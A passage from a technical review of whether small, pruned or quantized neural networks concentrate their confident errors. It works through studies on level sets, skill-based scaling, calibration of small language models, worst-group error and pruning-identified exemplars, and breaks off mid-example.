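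An attack by Tramèr and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. A defence for handwritten digits came with a proof that, for 87% of test images, no pixel change up to a set size would alter the network's correct answer. The attackers altered digits within that limit so that people saw a different digit, and the network's agreement with human labels fell to 60%. The proof was still valid, but once the true label had changed, the stable answer it guaranteed was wrong, as in the ball around h.

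### From a goose to a terrier

Balasubramanian and colleagues then tested how far a network's confident answer extends in practice. A **level set** is the set of all inputs that get the same confidence for a given class. Their algorithm starts from a source image, such as a goose, and moves towards a target image from another class, such as a Scottish terrier:

1. Subtract the current image from the target to get a direction of travel.
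2. Remove the part of that direction that would change the network's loss for "goose", and take a step along what remains.
3. Add a small correction that raises the confidence in "goose", with a limit on how much any pixel can change.
4. Repeat, and stop if the confidence falls too far below that of the source image.

A standard ResNet-50 labelled every image along the way as a goose with very high confidence, including the last one, which looks like a terrier.

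The researchers repeated this for about 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five random targets each. They used ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer called DeiT-S. The adversarially trained versions had been trained on images altered to cause misclassification. The researchers measured each model's confidence in the source class along the straight line from each source image to each end image. They also measured it across triangles with the source image at one corner and two end images at the others, by blending the three images in 66 proportions.

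| Network | Confidence on the source image | Mean confidence along lines | Mean confidence in triangles | Typical pixel difference between end image and target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.008 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.029 |
| DeiT-S | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.011 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.046 |

The pixel differences are root mean squares on a scale from 0 to 1, so the final images for the ordinary networks are almost identical to their targets. The final images for the adversarially trained DeiT-S still show traces of the source image.

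The high confidence along the lines is a stronger result than an ordinary adversarial attack would give. Under a standard targeted attack on 1,000 pairs of images, ResNet-50 was confident at both ends of the line, but its confidence fell to nearly zero in between. The goose region, by contrast, is connected, with arms that extend towards images of other classes. Adversarial training also made ResNet-50 much more confident inside the triangles. A network trained to ignore small, harmful changes may therefore also ignore large, meaningful ones.

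The experiment shows that a model can give the same confident answer across a very large region, including images that a person would label differently, but it doesn't show that ordinary photographs fall into such regions. The algorithm constructed the end images, and confidence dropped rapidly when the researchers continued even slightly past them in a straight line, so the unaltered terrier may well get the right label. The triangles consist mostly of blended pictures with no clear true label, so their average confidence is not an error rate. The evidence about blind spots is also indirect, because the experiment measured pixels and outputs but not feature vectors.

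### Fewer skills, more failed groups

All of these causes can affect a large model. The reason to expect more trouble in small ones comes from how much a network can learn. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that networks acquire separate skills, such as continuing a numerical sequence or recalling a particular fact. They call these skills quanta, which has nothing to do with storing weights at low precision. In their model, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and learns the most frequently needed skills first. The k-th skill is needed for a fraction p_k of inputs, which falls as a power law:

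p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

If each skill takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters learns about n = N / C skills. The inputs that need the remaining skills produce an excess loss proportional to n^−α, and so to N^−α. This matches the smooth curves researchers see when they plot average loss against model size, even though the network learns each skill all at once.

Suppose that eight groups of inputs each need one skill, and that they make up 40, 25, 15, 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1% of all inputs. A small model learns the first five groups and a larger one learns the first seven. If each model gets every input in an unlearned group wrong, the measures from the previous section give:

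| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 7% | 1% |
| Failed groups | 3 | 1 |
| Share of errors in the largest failed group | 57% | 100% |
| Error rate in the worst 5% of inputs | 100% | 20% |
| Error lift in the worst 5% | 14.3 | 20 |
| Share of errors in the worst 5% | 71% | 100% |

The small model makes seven times as many errors as the larger model and fails in more regions. But the larger model's errors all lie in a single region, so they are more clustered by both lift and share.

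Part of that result comes from stopping the list at eight groups, whereas the power law continues indefinitely. Without the cutoff, and with α = 0.4, the largest unlearned group would hold about 6% of the errors of a model that had learned five skills, but only about 0.8% for a model that had learned fifty, so the larger model's errors would be less concentrated. The capacity argument therefore implies that small models make more errors, but whether those errors are more concentrated depends on how many rare groups there are.

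### How well the skill model holds up

Michaud and colleagues first tested their model on an artificial task built to have the structure they assume. Each input is a string of 600 bits. The first 500 bits indicate which of 500 subtasks applies, and the answer is whether three particular bits among the other 100 add up to an odd or even number. Each subtask uses a different set of three bits. They made some subtasks much more common than others, then trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons.

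Wider networks learned more subtasks, roughly from most to least frequent. Networks failed a given subtask below a rough threshold size and succeeded above it. The order was less regular when width increased than when the amount of training data increased, perhaps because the random starting weights influence which subtasks a network learns. If so, two small models of the same size could fail on different groups.

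Real language models fit this picture less well. Michaud and colleagues measured the losses of Pythia models, with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters outside the embedding layers, on about 10 million tokens (words or parts of words). Some tokens became predictable abruptly at one model size, but most improved gradually over several. The researchers suggest this is because predicting most tokens takes several skills, but acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete. If learning is mostly gradual, a smaller model would be slightly worse on many groups instead of failing entirely on a few, and its errors would cluster less.

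They then sorted 10,000 tokens into groups that seemed to rely on the same skill, by comparing how training on each token would change the model's weights. The group sizes fell off roughly as the power law predicts. However, they only used tokens that the smallest Pythia model already predicted correctly and with confidence, so the groups show what a small model has learned, not where it fails.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the skill model usually predicts the effect of adding parameters accurately but underestimates the effect of longer training. Michaud and colleagues saw the same thing on their artificial task, where the exponent for training time was about 0.45 and their theory predicted 0.29. Because this error concerns training time, it only slightly weakens an argument about model size. But an accurate prediction of average loss is weak support for the claim about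 failed groups, because many different patterns of failure can produce the same average.

The X-ray results are a more direct problem for the skill model, which orders skills by how often they are needed and assumes that each takes the same capacity. Networks detected metal hardware, which made up 11% of limb abnormalities, far better than degenerative disease, which made up 43%. Inaccurate labels explain some of that gap, but a rare group with an obvious sign probably also takes less capacity to learn than a common group with a subtle one.

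### Is an unlearned group a blind spot?

A network that hasn't learned one of the parity subtasks can only guess on it, so it is wrong half the time. Its confidence is near 0.5, and anyone who reviewed its uncertain answers would notice the errors. Michaud and colleagues consider a similar case in language, in which a model without the relevant skill predicts words by their overall frequency, whatever the context. Its confidence is also low. Groups that a model has failed to learn in this way are not blind spots, because the errors are not confident.

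Errors are confident only when the model mistakes a rare group for a common one. In the eight-group example, suppose the 4% and 40% groups have different labels, and the small model has no room for the feature that separates them. It gives both groups nearly the same feature vectors. Of every 44 inputs from these two groups, 40 have the common label, so a well-calibrated model assigns that label to all 44 with a confidence of 0.91 and gets the whole 4% group wrong. If the model confused the 1% group with the 40% group instead, its confidence would be 0.98, so the rarest groups would produce the most confident errors.

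However, the region that contains the mixture has an error rate of only 9%, which matches the model's confidence. The model gets every example in the rare group wrong, but it has no blind spot in its own feature space, and the shuffling test would find no clustering there. A larger model might keep the rare group's vectors separate and still place them on the wrong side of the boundary, as the chest X-ray network seems to have done with many untreated patients. The larger model would then have a blind spot. Losing capacity could therefore reduce clustering in a model's own feature space while making the model fail on more groups defined from outside, by a radiologist's labels or a larger model's features.

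### A bound that ignores model size

*Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (Rajput, 2026) proves a lower limit on a trained model's sensitivity to a misleading cue, and states that this limit depends on neither the model's capacity nor the amount of data. If the theorem concerned blind spots as defined here, models of every size would share some minimum level of the problem.

The proof uses a simple prediction task in which the target is a number:

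y = w_s · s + ρ (w_n · n) + noise

Here s is the real signal and n is a nuisance, such as scanner artefacts that happen to correlate with a diagnosis. Both consist of independent, normally distributed numbers, and w_s and w_n are vectors of length 1. An encoder turns the input into a feature vector, and a decoder turns that vector into a prediction. The decoder's output can change by at most L times the change in the feature vector. The argument has four steps:

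1. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is w_s · s + ρ (w_n · n). Ignoring the nuisance adds exactly ρ² to the loss.
2. The best prediction therefore changes by ρ for each unit that the nuisance moves along w_n.
3. Since the decoder multiplies changes by at most L, the feature vector must move by at least ρ / L on average.
4. Small random noise of standard deviation σ in the input then moves the feature vector by an average squared distance of at least about σ²ρ² / L².

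With ρ = 0.5, L = 2 and σ = 0.1, the typical movement is at least 0.025. This lower bound is meaningful only relative to the scale of the features. Making every feature vector ten times shorter and the decoder ten times steeper would leave the predictions unchanged but reduce the bound to 0.0025.

The independence from capacity also assumes that the model has enough capacity to approximate the best possible prediction. Rajput's supporting lemma states this requirement, which the first step depends on. A model too small to represent the nuisance could ignore it, and the limit would not apply. In the linear task, a model can easily meet the requirement because one feature can hold the entire prediction, but a small network that classifies photographs may well fail it. The theorem therefore leaves out some of the lightweight models relevant to this report.

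More importantly, the theorem is about a different problem. It doesn't involve classes or confidence scores, and it sets a lower limit on how much the features can move, whereas the goose experiment found outputs that changed too little. A model can be very sensitive to scanner artefacts and still give correct answers, or give wrong ones with low confidence. Rajput extends the result to classification only through a rough scaling argument with unspecified constants, and reports that the limit is loose by a factor of 100 to 1,000 for a small vision transformer.

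Rajput's experiments with that transformer on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, show that low sensitivity does not guarantee well-separated classes. Adversarial training reduced a measure of the network's overall sensitivity from 34.58 to 2.99. But the average distance between images of the same class, divided by the distance between class centres, rose from 1.093 to 1.353, so the classes overlapped more. These figures describe the layout of whole classes, so they don't show whether the errors cluster.

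The first step of the proof is relevant to the chest drains. Ignoring a cue that predicts the label in training lowers accuracy, so training rewards a network of any size for using it. Extra capacity would not have reduced the benefit of using the drains, but it might have let the network also learn the faint edge of a collapsed lung, where a smaller one would have had room only for the drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a single network on those images, so their results can't show whether a larger one would have found more of the untreated patients.

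## Do models trained small fail in a more concentrated way?

The answer depends on how concentration is measured. Alnemari and colleagues trained image networks of 18 sizes on the same data, and the smallest misclassified about 90% of the images in the five hardest classes. But it also made many errors in other classes, so those five classes accounted for a smaller share of its errors than they did for a much larger network. The smallest networks had low confidence when they were wrong, whereas small language models often state high confidence in wrong answers. No study seems to have measured whether confident errors cluster more in the feature spaces of small models than in those of large ones.

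### Ninety networks trained on the same photographs

Alnemari and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a set of photographs only 32 pixels wide, divided equally among 100 classes. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, or 100 test images per class. They trained a plain convolutional network in eight widths, from 22,000 to 4.7 million parameters, and MobileNetV2 in ten widths, from 214,000 to 19.8 million. They trained each version five times from different random starting weights, for a total of 90 networks.

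Accuracy rose from 41.7% for the smallest plain network to 75.3% for the largest. MobileNetV2's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 70.2%, but more than doubling its size from 9 million parameters to the largest version added only 0.14 percentage points. The most detailed results are for the plain networks.

The researchers often call the smaller networks compressed, but they trained every network from scratch, so the results are about models trained small. They varied only the networks' width and used a single dataset.

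### Mostly the same errors, plus many more

The **Jaccard index** measures how much two networks' errors overlap. It is the number of images both networks get wrong, divided by the number at least one gets wrong. It is 1 if they get exactly the same images wrong and 0 if they have no errors in common. For the smallest and largest plain networks, it averaged 0.35 over 25 pairs.

That number means little without something to compare it with. The small network has an error rate of 0.583 and the large one 0.247. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.583 × 0.247 = 0.144 of the images, and at least one would be wrong on 0.583 + 0.247 − 0.144 = 0.686. The index would then be 0.144 / 0.686 = 0.21. If the small network were wrong on every image the large one got wrong, the index would be 0.247 / 0.583 = 0.42. The real value lies between the two.

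Alnemari and colleagues conclude that the difference in size "changes the identity of 65% of errors", which overstates the change. I converted the index back into counts. On the 10,000 test images, the networks share about 2,150 errors, the small one alone makes another 3,680, and the large one alone makes another 320. The small network repeats about 87% of the large network's errors, compared with 58% if the errors were independent. The index is low mainly because the small network makes so many additional errors.

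Even the 320 errors that only the large network makes may not be due to its size. Two networks of the smallest size that differ only in starting weights have an index of 0.70, so each gets about 1,000 images wrong that the other gets right. Networks of neighbouring sizes have an index between 0.65 and 0.72, so a small step in size changes the errors about as much as new starting weights do.

The counts support the researchers' practical advice to test a model at the size it will run at. The large network fails on only about 37% of the images that the small one fails on, so a list of the large network's failures would leave out most of the small network's.

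### The five hardest classes

The smallest plain network was 10.2% accurate on the five hardest classes, compared with 52.6% for the largest. On the five easiest, they were 78.3% and 94.0% accurate. Alnemari and colleagues call this "triage", meaning that a small network learns the easy classes but barely learns the hard ones.

The first two rows of this table come from the published accuracies, and the rest is arithmetic:

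| | Smallest plain network | Largest plain network |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 58.3% | 24.7% |
| Error rate in the five hardest classes | 89.8% | 47.4% |
| Error lift in those classes | 1.54 | 1.92 |
| Highest possible lift | 1.72 | 4.05 |
| Share of all errors | 7.7% | 9.6% |
| Odds of an error, divided by the overall odds | 6.3 | 2.8 |

The small network has a much higher error rate in the hardest classes, but the large network's errors are more concentrated there, by both lift and share. The measures disagree for these real networks as they did in the earlier invented example.

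The ceiling on lift explains part of it, since the smallest network is already close to its maximum of 1.72. Dividing each lift by its ceiling doesn't help, because that just gives the error rate inside the classes again. The odds of an error (the chance of being wrong divided by the chance of being right) have no ceiling, and by that measure the small network's errors are more concentrated.

If all 100 classes were equally hard, the five with the worst scores would still have a lift of about 1.17 for the small network and 1.35 for the large one, because scores vary by chance with only 100 images per class. Some of the large network's higher lift may therefore be noise.

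The researchers' own measure of inequality has a similar weakness. The **Gini coefficient** of class accuracy is the average difference in accuracy between two classes, divided by twice the average accuracy. It is 0 when all classes have the same accuracy. It was 0.26 for the smallest plain network and 0.09 for the largest, whereas sampling alone would give about 0.07 and 0.03 if all classes were equally hard. But the small network's coefficient is high partly because the difference is divided by a low average accuracy. The differences between classes average about 21 points for the small network and 13 for the large one. Dividing these by twice the average error rate instead gives the Gini coefficient of class error, which again reverses the order, at about 0.18 for the small network and 0.27 for the large one.

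I think the error rate matters most to anyone whose photograph belongs to a hard class, and by that measure the small network is worse. Lift and share are more useful to an engineer who wants to know whether fixing a few classes would remove most of the errors. It wouldn't for either network, because more than 90% of the errors are in the other 95 classes.

These classes are also only a rough substitute for regions of feature space. The hardest ones include boy and girl, maple and oak, and leopard and tiger. If a network gives photographs of boys and girls nearly the same feature vectors, they share one region, and the network may be uncertain about everything in it. A class with a good average score can also contain a blind spot, as a dog class would if the network failed only on white dogs. The results show that small networks neglect hard classes. Alnemari and colleagues extend this conclusion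 to rare medical conditions and unusual traffic scenes, but their data can't test the effect of rarity because all the CIFAR-100 classes are equally common.

### Low confidence in the smallest networks

The smallest plain network had an average confidence of 0.57 when it was right and 0.32 when it was wrong. Many of its errors would therefore fall below the 0.65 threshold that earlier searches used for confident errors.

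The errors of mid-sized networks are more worrying. The plain network with 1.2 million parameters had an average confidence of 0.83 but an accuracy of only 71.8%. Even if its confidence had been 1.0 on every correct answer, it would still have averaged 0.40 on the wrong ones. If it averaged a more realistic 0.92 on correct answers, it would have averaged 0.60 on wrong ones.

ECE follows the same pattern. It was 0.013 for the smallest plain network, peaked at 0.110 for the one with 1.2 million parameters, and fell to 0.082 for the largest. For MobileNetV2, it rose from 0.016 to 0.072 with no peak in the middle.

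Alnemari and colleagues warn against reading too much into the ECE of 0.013. They attribute it mainly to the network's mean confidence (0.425) being close to its accuracy (41.7%). If the network gave every image a confidence of 0.42, its ECE would also be near zero, but its scores would be useless for picking out errors.

This explanation is only partly right. Gaps between confidence and accuracy in different confidence bins can't cancel in ECE, and the smallest network spread its predictions over a range of confidence levels. Its ECE of 0.013 therefore means that the gaps were small in the bins that held most of its predictions. But even a well-calibrated model can have blind spots.

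The top bins may also be badly calibrated with little effect on ECE. Suppose only 2% of predictions have a confidence above 0.9, and these average 95% confidence but are right only 65% of the time. They would add just 0.006 to the ECE. These predictions matter most for blind spots, but they count for little in the ECE of a network that is rarely confident. The paper gives average confidences but not the number of errors above any confidence threshold, so its results don't show which size of network makes the largest number of high-confidence errors.

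### Larger image networks and overconfidence

The usual view that large networks are overconfident comes from Guo and colleagues. They also used CIFAR-100, comparing LeNet, an old five-layer network, with a 110-layer ResNet. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy, while LeNet's confidence was close to its accuracy. When they made ResNets deeper or wider, expected calibration error (ECE) rose substantially.

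They suggest that this happens because a network that already classifies nearly all the training images correctly can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence. In one of their runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss rose, so the network became more accurate but less well calibrated.

A network with 22,000 parameters probably never reaches that point, which would explain why the smallest networks in the tiny-regime study were well calibrated. The largest plain network seemed to reach it, with almost no training loss and a test error of 24.7%. But this account doesn't explain why ECE improved again between 1.2 million and 4.7 million parameters.

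The link between size and overconfidence is weaker in later image models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* covers 180 models from 16 families. In most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs. After temperature scaling, a smaller model from a ResNet-based family had an ECE of about 0.019, and a larger one had an ECE of about 0.027. Differences between families mattered more, and size couldn't explain them. Under distribution shift, such as blurred images, the trend reversed and larger models were better calibrated. A small model that is well calibrated on its own test set may therefore become poorly calibrated when the images change.

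### Small language models that sound certain

Small language models behave quite differently from tiny image networks, at least when asked to state their confidence in words or numbers. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a median stated confidence between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on each of two question sets. Larger models were better calibrated, but only because their accuracy rose towards their stated confidence, which hardly changed.

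The smallest model named there, Qwen2.5-0.5B, has half a billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions, it got 22.4% right, while guessing would score about 26%. Its median confidence was at least 0.80, so at least half of its answers had a confidence of 0.80 or more. Even if all its correct answers were in that half, it was wrong that confidently on at least about 28% of all the questions.

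Results on wording are similar. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that 49% of strongly worded answers from Llama-3.1 8B were wrong, compared with 39% for the 70B version and 15% for GPT-4o. Each Llama model was about as accurate when its wording was strong as when it was weak, so the gap between the two probably reflects their overall accuracy more than any difference in how well they judged their own answers.

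Difficulty may explain some of the effect of model size on overconfidence. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Wen and colleagues that small models are overconfident throughout, while large ones are underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that overconfidence increased as a task got harder, and that models were underconfident on two question sets where they did very well. Any fixed set of questions is harder for a small model, so it may look more overconfident than a large one even if both would behave the same on questions they found equally hard.

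Smaller models sometimes do better. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Llama-3-8B-Chat did much better than the 70-billion-parameter version, which was very overconfident, and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma slightly outperformed the 7-billion version. But the task was to estimate how certain climate scientists were about various statements, and a model can misjudge the scientists' certainty without being overconfident about its own answers.

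Differences in training make the effect of size even harder to isolate. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) reports worse calibration for models such as Qwen2.5 7B than for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but these models differ in much more than size. Studies also disagree on whether post-training improves or harms calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that instruction tuning and similar steps improved calibration in Qwen3 models of every size. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that instruction tuning harmed calibration in six recent open models. The usual chat format made calibration worse, because models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the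 user's.

The image and language results use different measures of confidence, so they don't contradict each other. An image classifier's confidence is a softmax output, which training adjusts directly against the correct labels. A language model's stated confidence of 90% is text it generates, and a small model can learn to produce confident-sounding text without learning when it is wrong. So a lightweight language model may make many confident errors where a tiny image network makes few. The image and language studies count these errors but don't show whether they occur on similar inputs.

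### Does a larger model help the worst-served group?

Researchers have also asked whether larger models have a lower **worst-group error**, which is the highest error rate in any group of inputs. They define the groups in advance by combining the label with a misleading cue. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the label is blonde or non-blonde hair and the cue is gender, because few of the blonde people are men. In Waterbirds, the label is the type of bird and the cue is whether the background is water or land.

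Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that larger models could have much higher worst-group error than smaller ones. On CelebA, their narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit every training image exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, they trained classifiers of different sizes on features from a fixed network. A small classifier had the lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, and every classifier that fitted all the training data had at least 42.4%. Average error fell with size on both datasets, so an overall test score would have favoured the larger models.

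They had trained all these models with extra weight on the small groups. Each example's loss was divided by its group's share of the training data, so the few blonde men counted as much in total as the many blonde women. A small network can't fit every image, and getting the blonde men wrong adds a lot to its loss, so it has to learn features that work for both sexes. A large network can memorise the blonde men one by one. Its loss on them is then close to zero even after multiplying by a large weight, so nothing in training stops it from relying on gender for everyone else.

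Artificial data supported this account. In a set of 3,000 examples where the cue was right 90% of the time, larger models had higher worst-group error. When the researchers made the groups equal in size or replaced the cue with noise, the larger models did better.

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion about size in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, using ordinary training, which needs no group labels. They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT, a language model. Larger models did no worse on the worst group in any setting. Among models pre-trained on other data, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs. Size made little difference when models were trained from scratch.

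The two results are compatible. Sagawa and colleagues also found that worst-group error was poor at every model size with ordinary training. When Pham and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds experiment with ordinary training, worst-group error stayed around 50% even for large classifiers. Weighting the groups reduced a small classifier's worst-group error to 26.6%, but larger classifiers lost most of that benefit. A small model can therefore be the better choice for an engineer who knows the groups and trains from scratch. Without group labels, a large pre-trained model is usually safer.

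In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that the outcome also depends on how engineers balance the classes, which requires only the ordinary labels. They fine-tuned pre-trained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With a suitable balancing method, larger models improved worst-group accuracy by up to 12 points when they fitted all the training data, and by up to 40 points when they didn't. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, larger models did no better and sometimes worse.

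It isn't obvious which method of balancing the classes to use. On CelebA, repeating blonde images to balance the classes caused worst-group accuracy to collapse during long training, probably because the network saw the same few blonde men so often that it memorised them. Discarding non-blonde images worked better. On Waterbirds, however, discarding images of the larger class removed landbirds on water, which were already scarce, and lowered worst-group accuracy.

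The largest recent comparison gives little reason to expect size to help. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models that match images to text, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, without training them further. Besides CelebA, it used UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can mislead a model about the type of car.

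| | Correlation with number of parameters | Average change from a larger image encoder |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.68 | +2.6 points |
| CelebA worst-group accuracy | 0.48 | −0.6 points |
| UrbanCars worst-group accuracy | 0.05 | −4.2 points |

The last column is more informative because it compares models that share a design family, training data, image resolution and patch size. On CelebA, the positive correlation disappears here, so it probably arose because larger models also tend to have more or better training data. The fall on UrbanCars is less certain than its average suggests. Of 26 comparisons, 12 showed an improvement and 13 a decline, so a few large drops account for much of the average fall.

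Training data mattered more. Models trained on one filtered collection of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. Those averages mix different designs, so filtering may not explain the entire gap.

Size was an unreliable guide for language models too. *HALF* (2025) gives fairness scores for Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. On tasks where bias could cause severe harm, such as medical and legal ones, the scores were 45.7%, 46.8% and 45.5%. On tasks with moderate potential for harm, the smallest model scored 37.7% and the largest only 26.7%. These scores measure bias rather than worst-group accuracy, so they are weaker evidence about concentrated errors.

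### The missing experiment

Worst-group studies measure errors on groups where researchers already suspect a model does badly, and they count all errors, however confident the model was. They don't test whether a small model has more or worse blind spots in its own feature space. The central claim about lightweight models therefore hasn't been tested directly, although several studies do part of what a direct test would require.

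*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) groups images in a space close to the one this question calls for, using vectors derived from a network's own gradients, which reflect how training examples affect its predictions. For a ResNet-18 with 69% accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the method found 25 groups, totaling 954 images, on which accuracy was only 34.9%. These groups had an error lift of about 2.1 and contained about 40% of all the errors. Some of the excess is due to selection, because the search looked for groups with an accuracy of at most 40%. The experiment also had no second network of a different size for comparison.

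Other work compares model sizes but doesn't look for clusters of errors. Lin and Huang (2026), in *Where Larger Models Excel*, took questions that a large language model answered correctly much more often than a smaller one from the same family. They had another model describe why the larger one succeeded, then sorted the descriptions into six clusters. The clusters group explanations rather than errors, and the study left out any question on which the smaller model did better.

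*CLASHarness* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, compares failures with chance. Each task has several checks, and for 12 of 15 models, passing all of them or failing at least four was more common than it would be if checks failed independently. This shows that failures cluster within a task, perhaps simply because one early mistake makes the later checks fail, but not that they cluster across similar tasks.

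The 90 networks from the tiny-regime study would be well suited to the missing experiment. Researchers could save each network's feature vectors for the 10,000 test images, run the shuffling test in each network's own feature space, and then compare the networks' error rates in one shared set of regions.

Choosing a confidence threshold would be the hard part. With a fixed threshold of 0.9, the smallest network might make too few confident errors for the test to detect clustering. Taking the most confident fifth of each network's predictions would give every network the same number of predictions, but some of the smallest network's "confident" errors might then have a confidence of only 0.6. A fixed threshold is closer to what a user would experience, since most systems that rely on confidence scores use one.

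## What do pruning, quantization and distillation do to errors?

When researchers compare a compressed model's answers with the original's one by one, they usually find that accuracy has barely changed but a noticeable share of the answers have, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Pruning and quantization mostly change answers that the original model was unsure of, so the new errors tend to have low confidence. Distillation can also pass on errors that the teacher makes with high confidence. In the studies below, the damage is concentrated in particular classes, images or languages, but none of them tests whether it is also concentrated in parts of the compressed model's own feature space.

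### Thirty dense networks against thirty pruned ones

The founding study is by Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* Two networks trained from different random weights already disagree on many images, so comparing one pruned network with one original would confuse the effect of pruning with luck. They therefore trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet without pruning ("dense" networks) and 30 more at each pruning level, removing the smallest weights gradually during training. They then compared the two populations in two ways:

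- **By class:** For each of the 1,000 classes, they took each network's accuracy on that class minus its overall accuracy. A class counted as affected if the dense and pruned values differed by more than chance would produce 5% of the time.
- **By image:** They found the label that the dense networks gave an image most often, and did the same for the pruned networks. If the two labels differed, the image was a **pruning-identified exemplar (PIE)**. This needs no true label.

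They also rounded trained networks to lower precision and ran the same comparisons:

| Compression | Accuracy | Classes affected | PIEs among 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
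| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit, fixed point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

At 50% pruning, accuracy fell by 0.8 points, which is about 400 images, but the most common answer changed on 2,193.

Some of these counts are close to what chance would give. With 1,000 tests at the 5% level, about 50 classes would seem affected even if compression did nothing, so the results for 16-bit rounding and 30% pruning are little evidence of an effect. The results for 70% and 90% pruning are far beyond chance. Some PIEs would probably appear without compression too. Rounding to 16 bits hardly alters a network, yet it produced more PIEs than 30% pruning did, so any two sets of 30 networks might disagree on nearly 2,000 images.

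A class can also count as affected because it gained accuracy relative to the others. But Hooker and colleagues report that the average loss was far larger than the average gain, so the losses were concentrated in fewer classes.

### Lost ability or bad labels?

Many of the answers that pruning changed were already wrong, so the forgetting suggested by the paper's title doesn't describe all of the changes. A dense network was right on only 39.8% of the PIEs found at 90% pruning, compared with 76.8% of all test images. These PIEs make up 10% of the test set but contain about 27% of the dense network's errors, an error lift of 2.6.

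Some of the images also have no clear right answer. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to examine 1,230 images without telling them which were PIEs:

| What the volunteers reported | PIEs | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or inadequate | 20% | 9% |
| Several objects in the image | 59% | 40% |
| Class very similar to other classes | 44% | 9% |
| Blurred or otherwise corrupted | 14% | 14% |

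If an image shows both a canoe and a paddle, a network that switches from one label to the other hasn't lost any ability. If the dataset's label is wrong, the change may be an improvement. Confusion between similar classes is better evidence of real loss, because a rock crab and a fiddler crab have different correct labels and telling them apart takes fine detail. An image can fall into several of these categories, so the table doesn't show what share of PIEs reflects lost ability.

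Tests on degraded images avoid the labelling problem because the labels stay the same while the image quality drops. In relative terms, networks with 90% of their weights pruned were 5% less accurate than dense ones on ordinary images, 8% less accurate on images with altered brightness, and 40% less accurate on images with impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with extreme values.

### Why a poorly fitted group loses more

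Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, derive a limit on how much a group can lose. Let θ be the trained weights and θ′ the weights after pruning, with the removed ones set to zero. The extra loss for group a is

R(a) = J(θ′; D_a) − J(θ; D_a)

where J is the average loss over the group's examples, D_a. Let d = ‖θ′ − θ‖ be the distance that pruning moves the weights. The derivation has three steps:

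1. For a small move, a Taylor expansion gives R(a) ≈ (θ′ − θ) · g_a + ½ (θ′ − θ)ᵀ H_a (θ′ − θ). The gradient g_a is the slope of the group's loss, and the Hessian H_a describes its curvature.
2. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the first term is at most ‖g_a‖ d.
3. The second term is at most ½ λ_a d², where λ_a is the largest eigenvalue of H_a, meaning the curvature in the steepest direction.

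Together these give

R(a) ≤ ‖g_a‖ d + ½ λ_a d² + terms of order d³

The distance d is the same for every group, so any difference in the bound comes from the gradient and the curvature. Training ends where the gradient of the overall loss is zero, but each group's own gradient may not be. For two groups of sizes n_a and n_b, the condition is n_a g_a + n_b g_b = 0. The two gradients therefore point in opposite directions, and if group b is smaller, its gradient is n_a / n_b times as long as group a's.

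Both terms also depend on how well the model fits the group. The gradient tends to be larger when the model's errors are larger. The curvature depends partly on p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for one of two classes. This product is largest when p is 0.5, which is on the decision boundary.

In an invented example, a common group has 20 times as many examples as a rare one. The model gives the right answer a probability of 0.98 in the common group and 0.60 in the rare group. Pruning moves the weights by 0.5 in a direction that raises the logit gap by 0.5 in one group and lowers it by 0.5 in the other.

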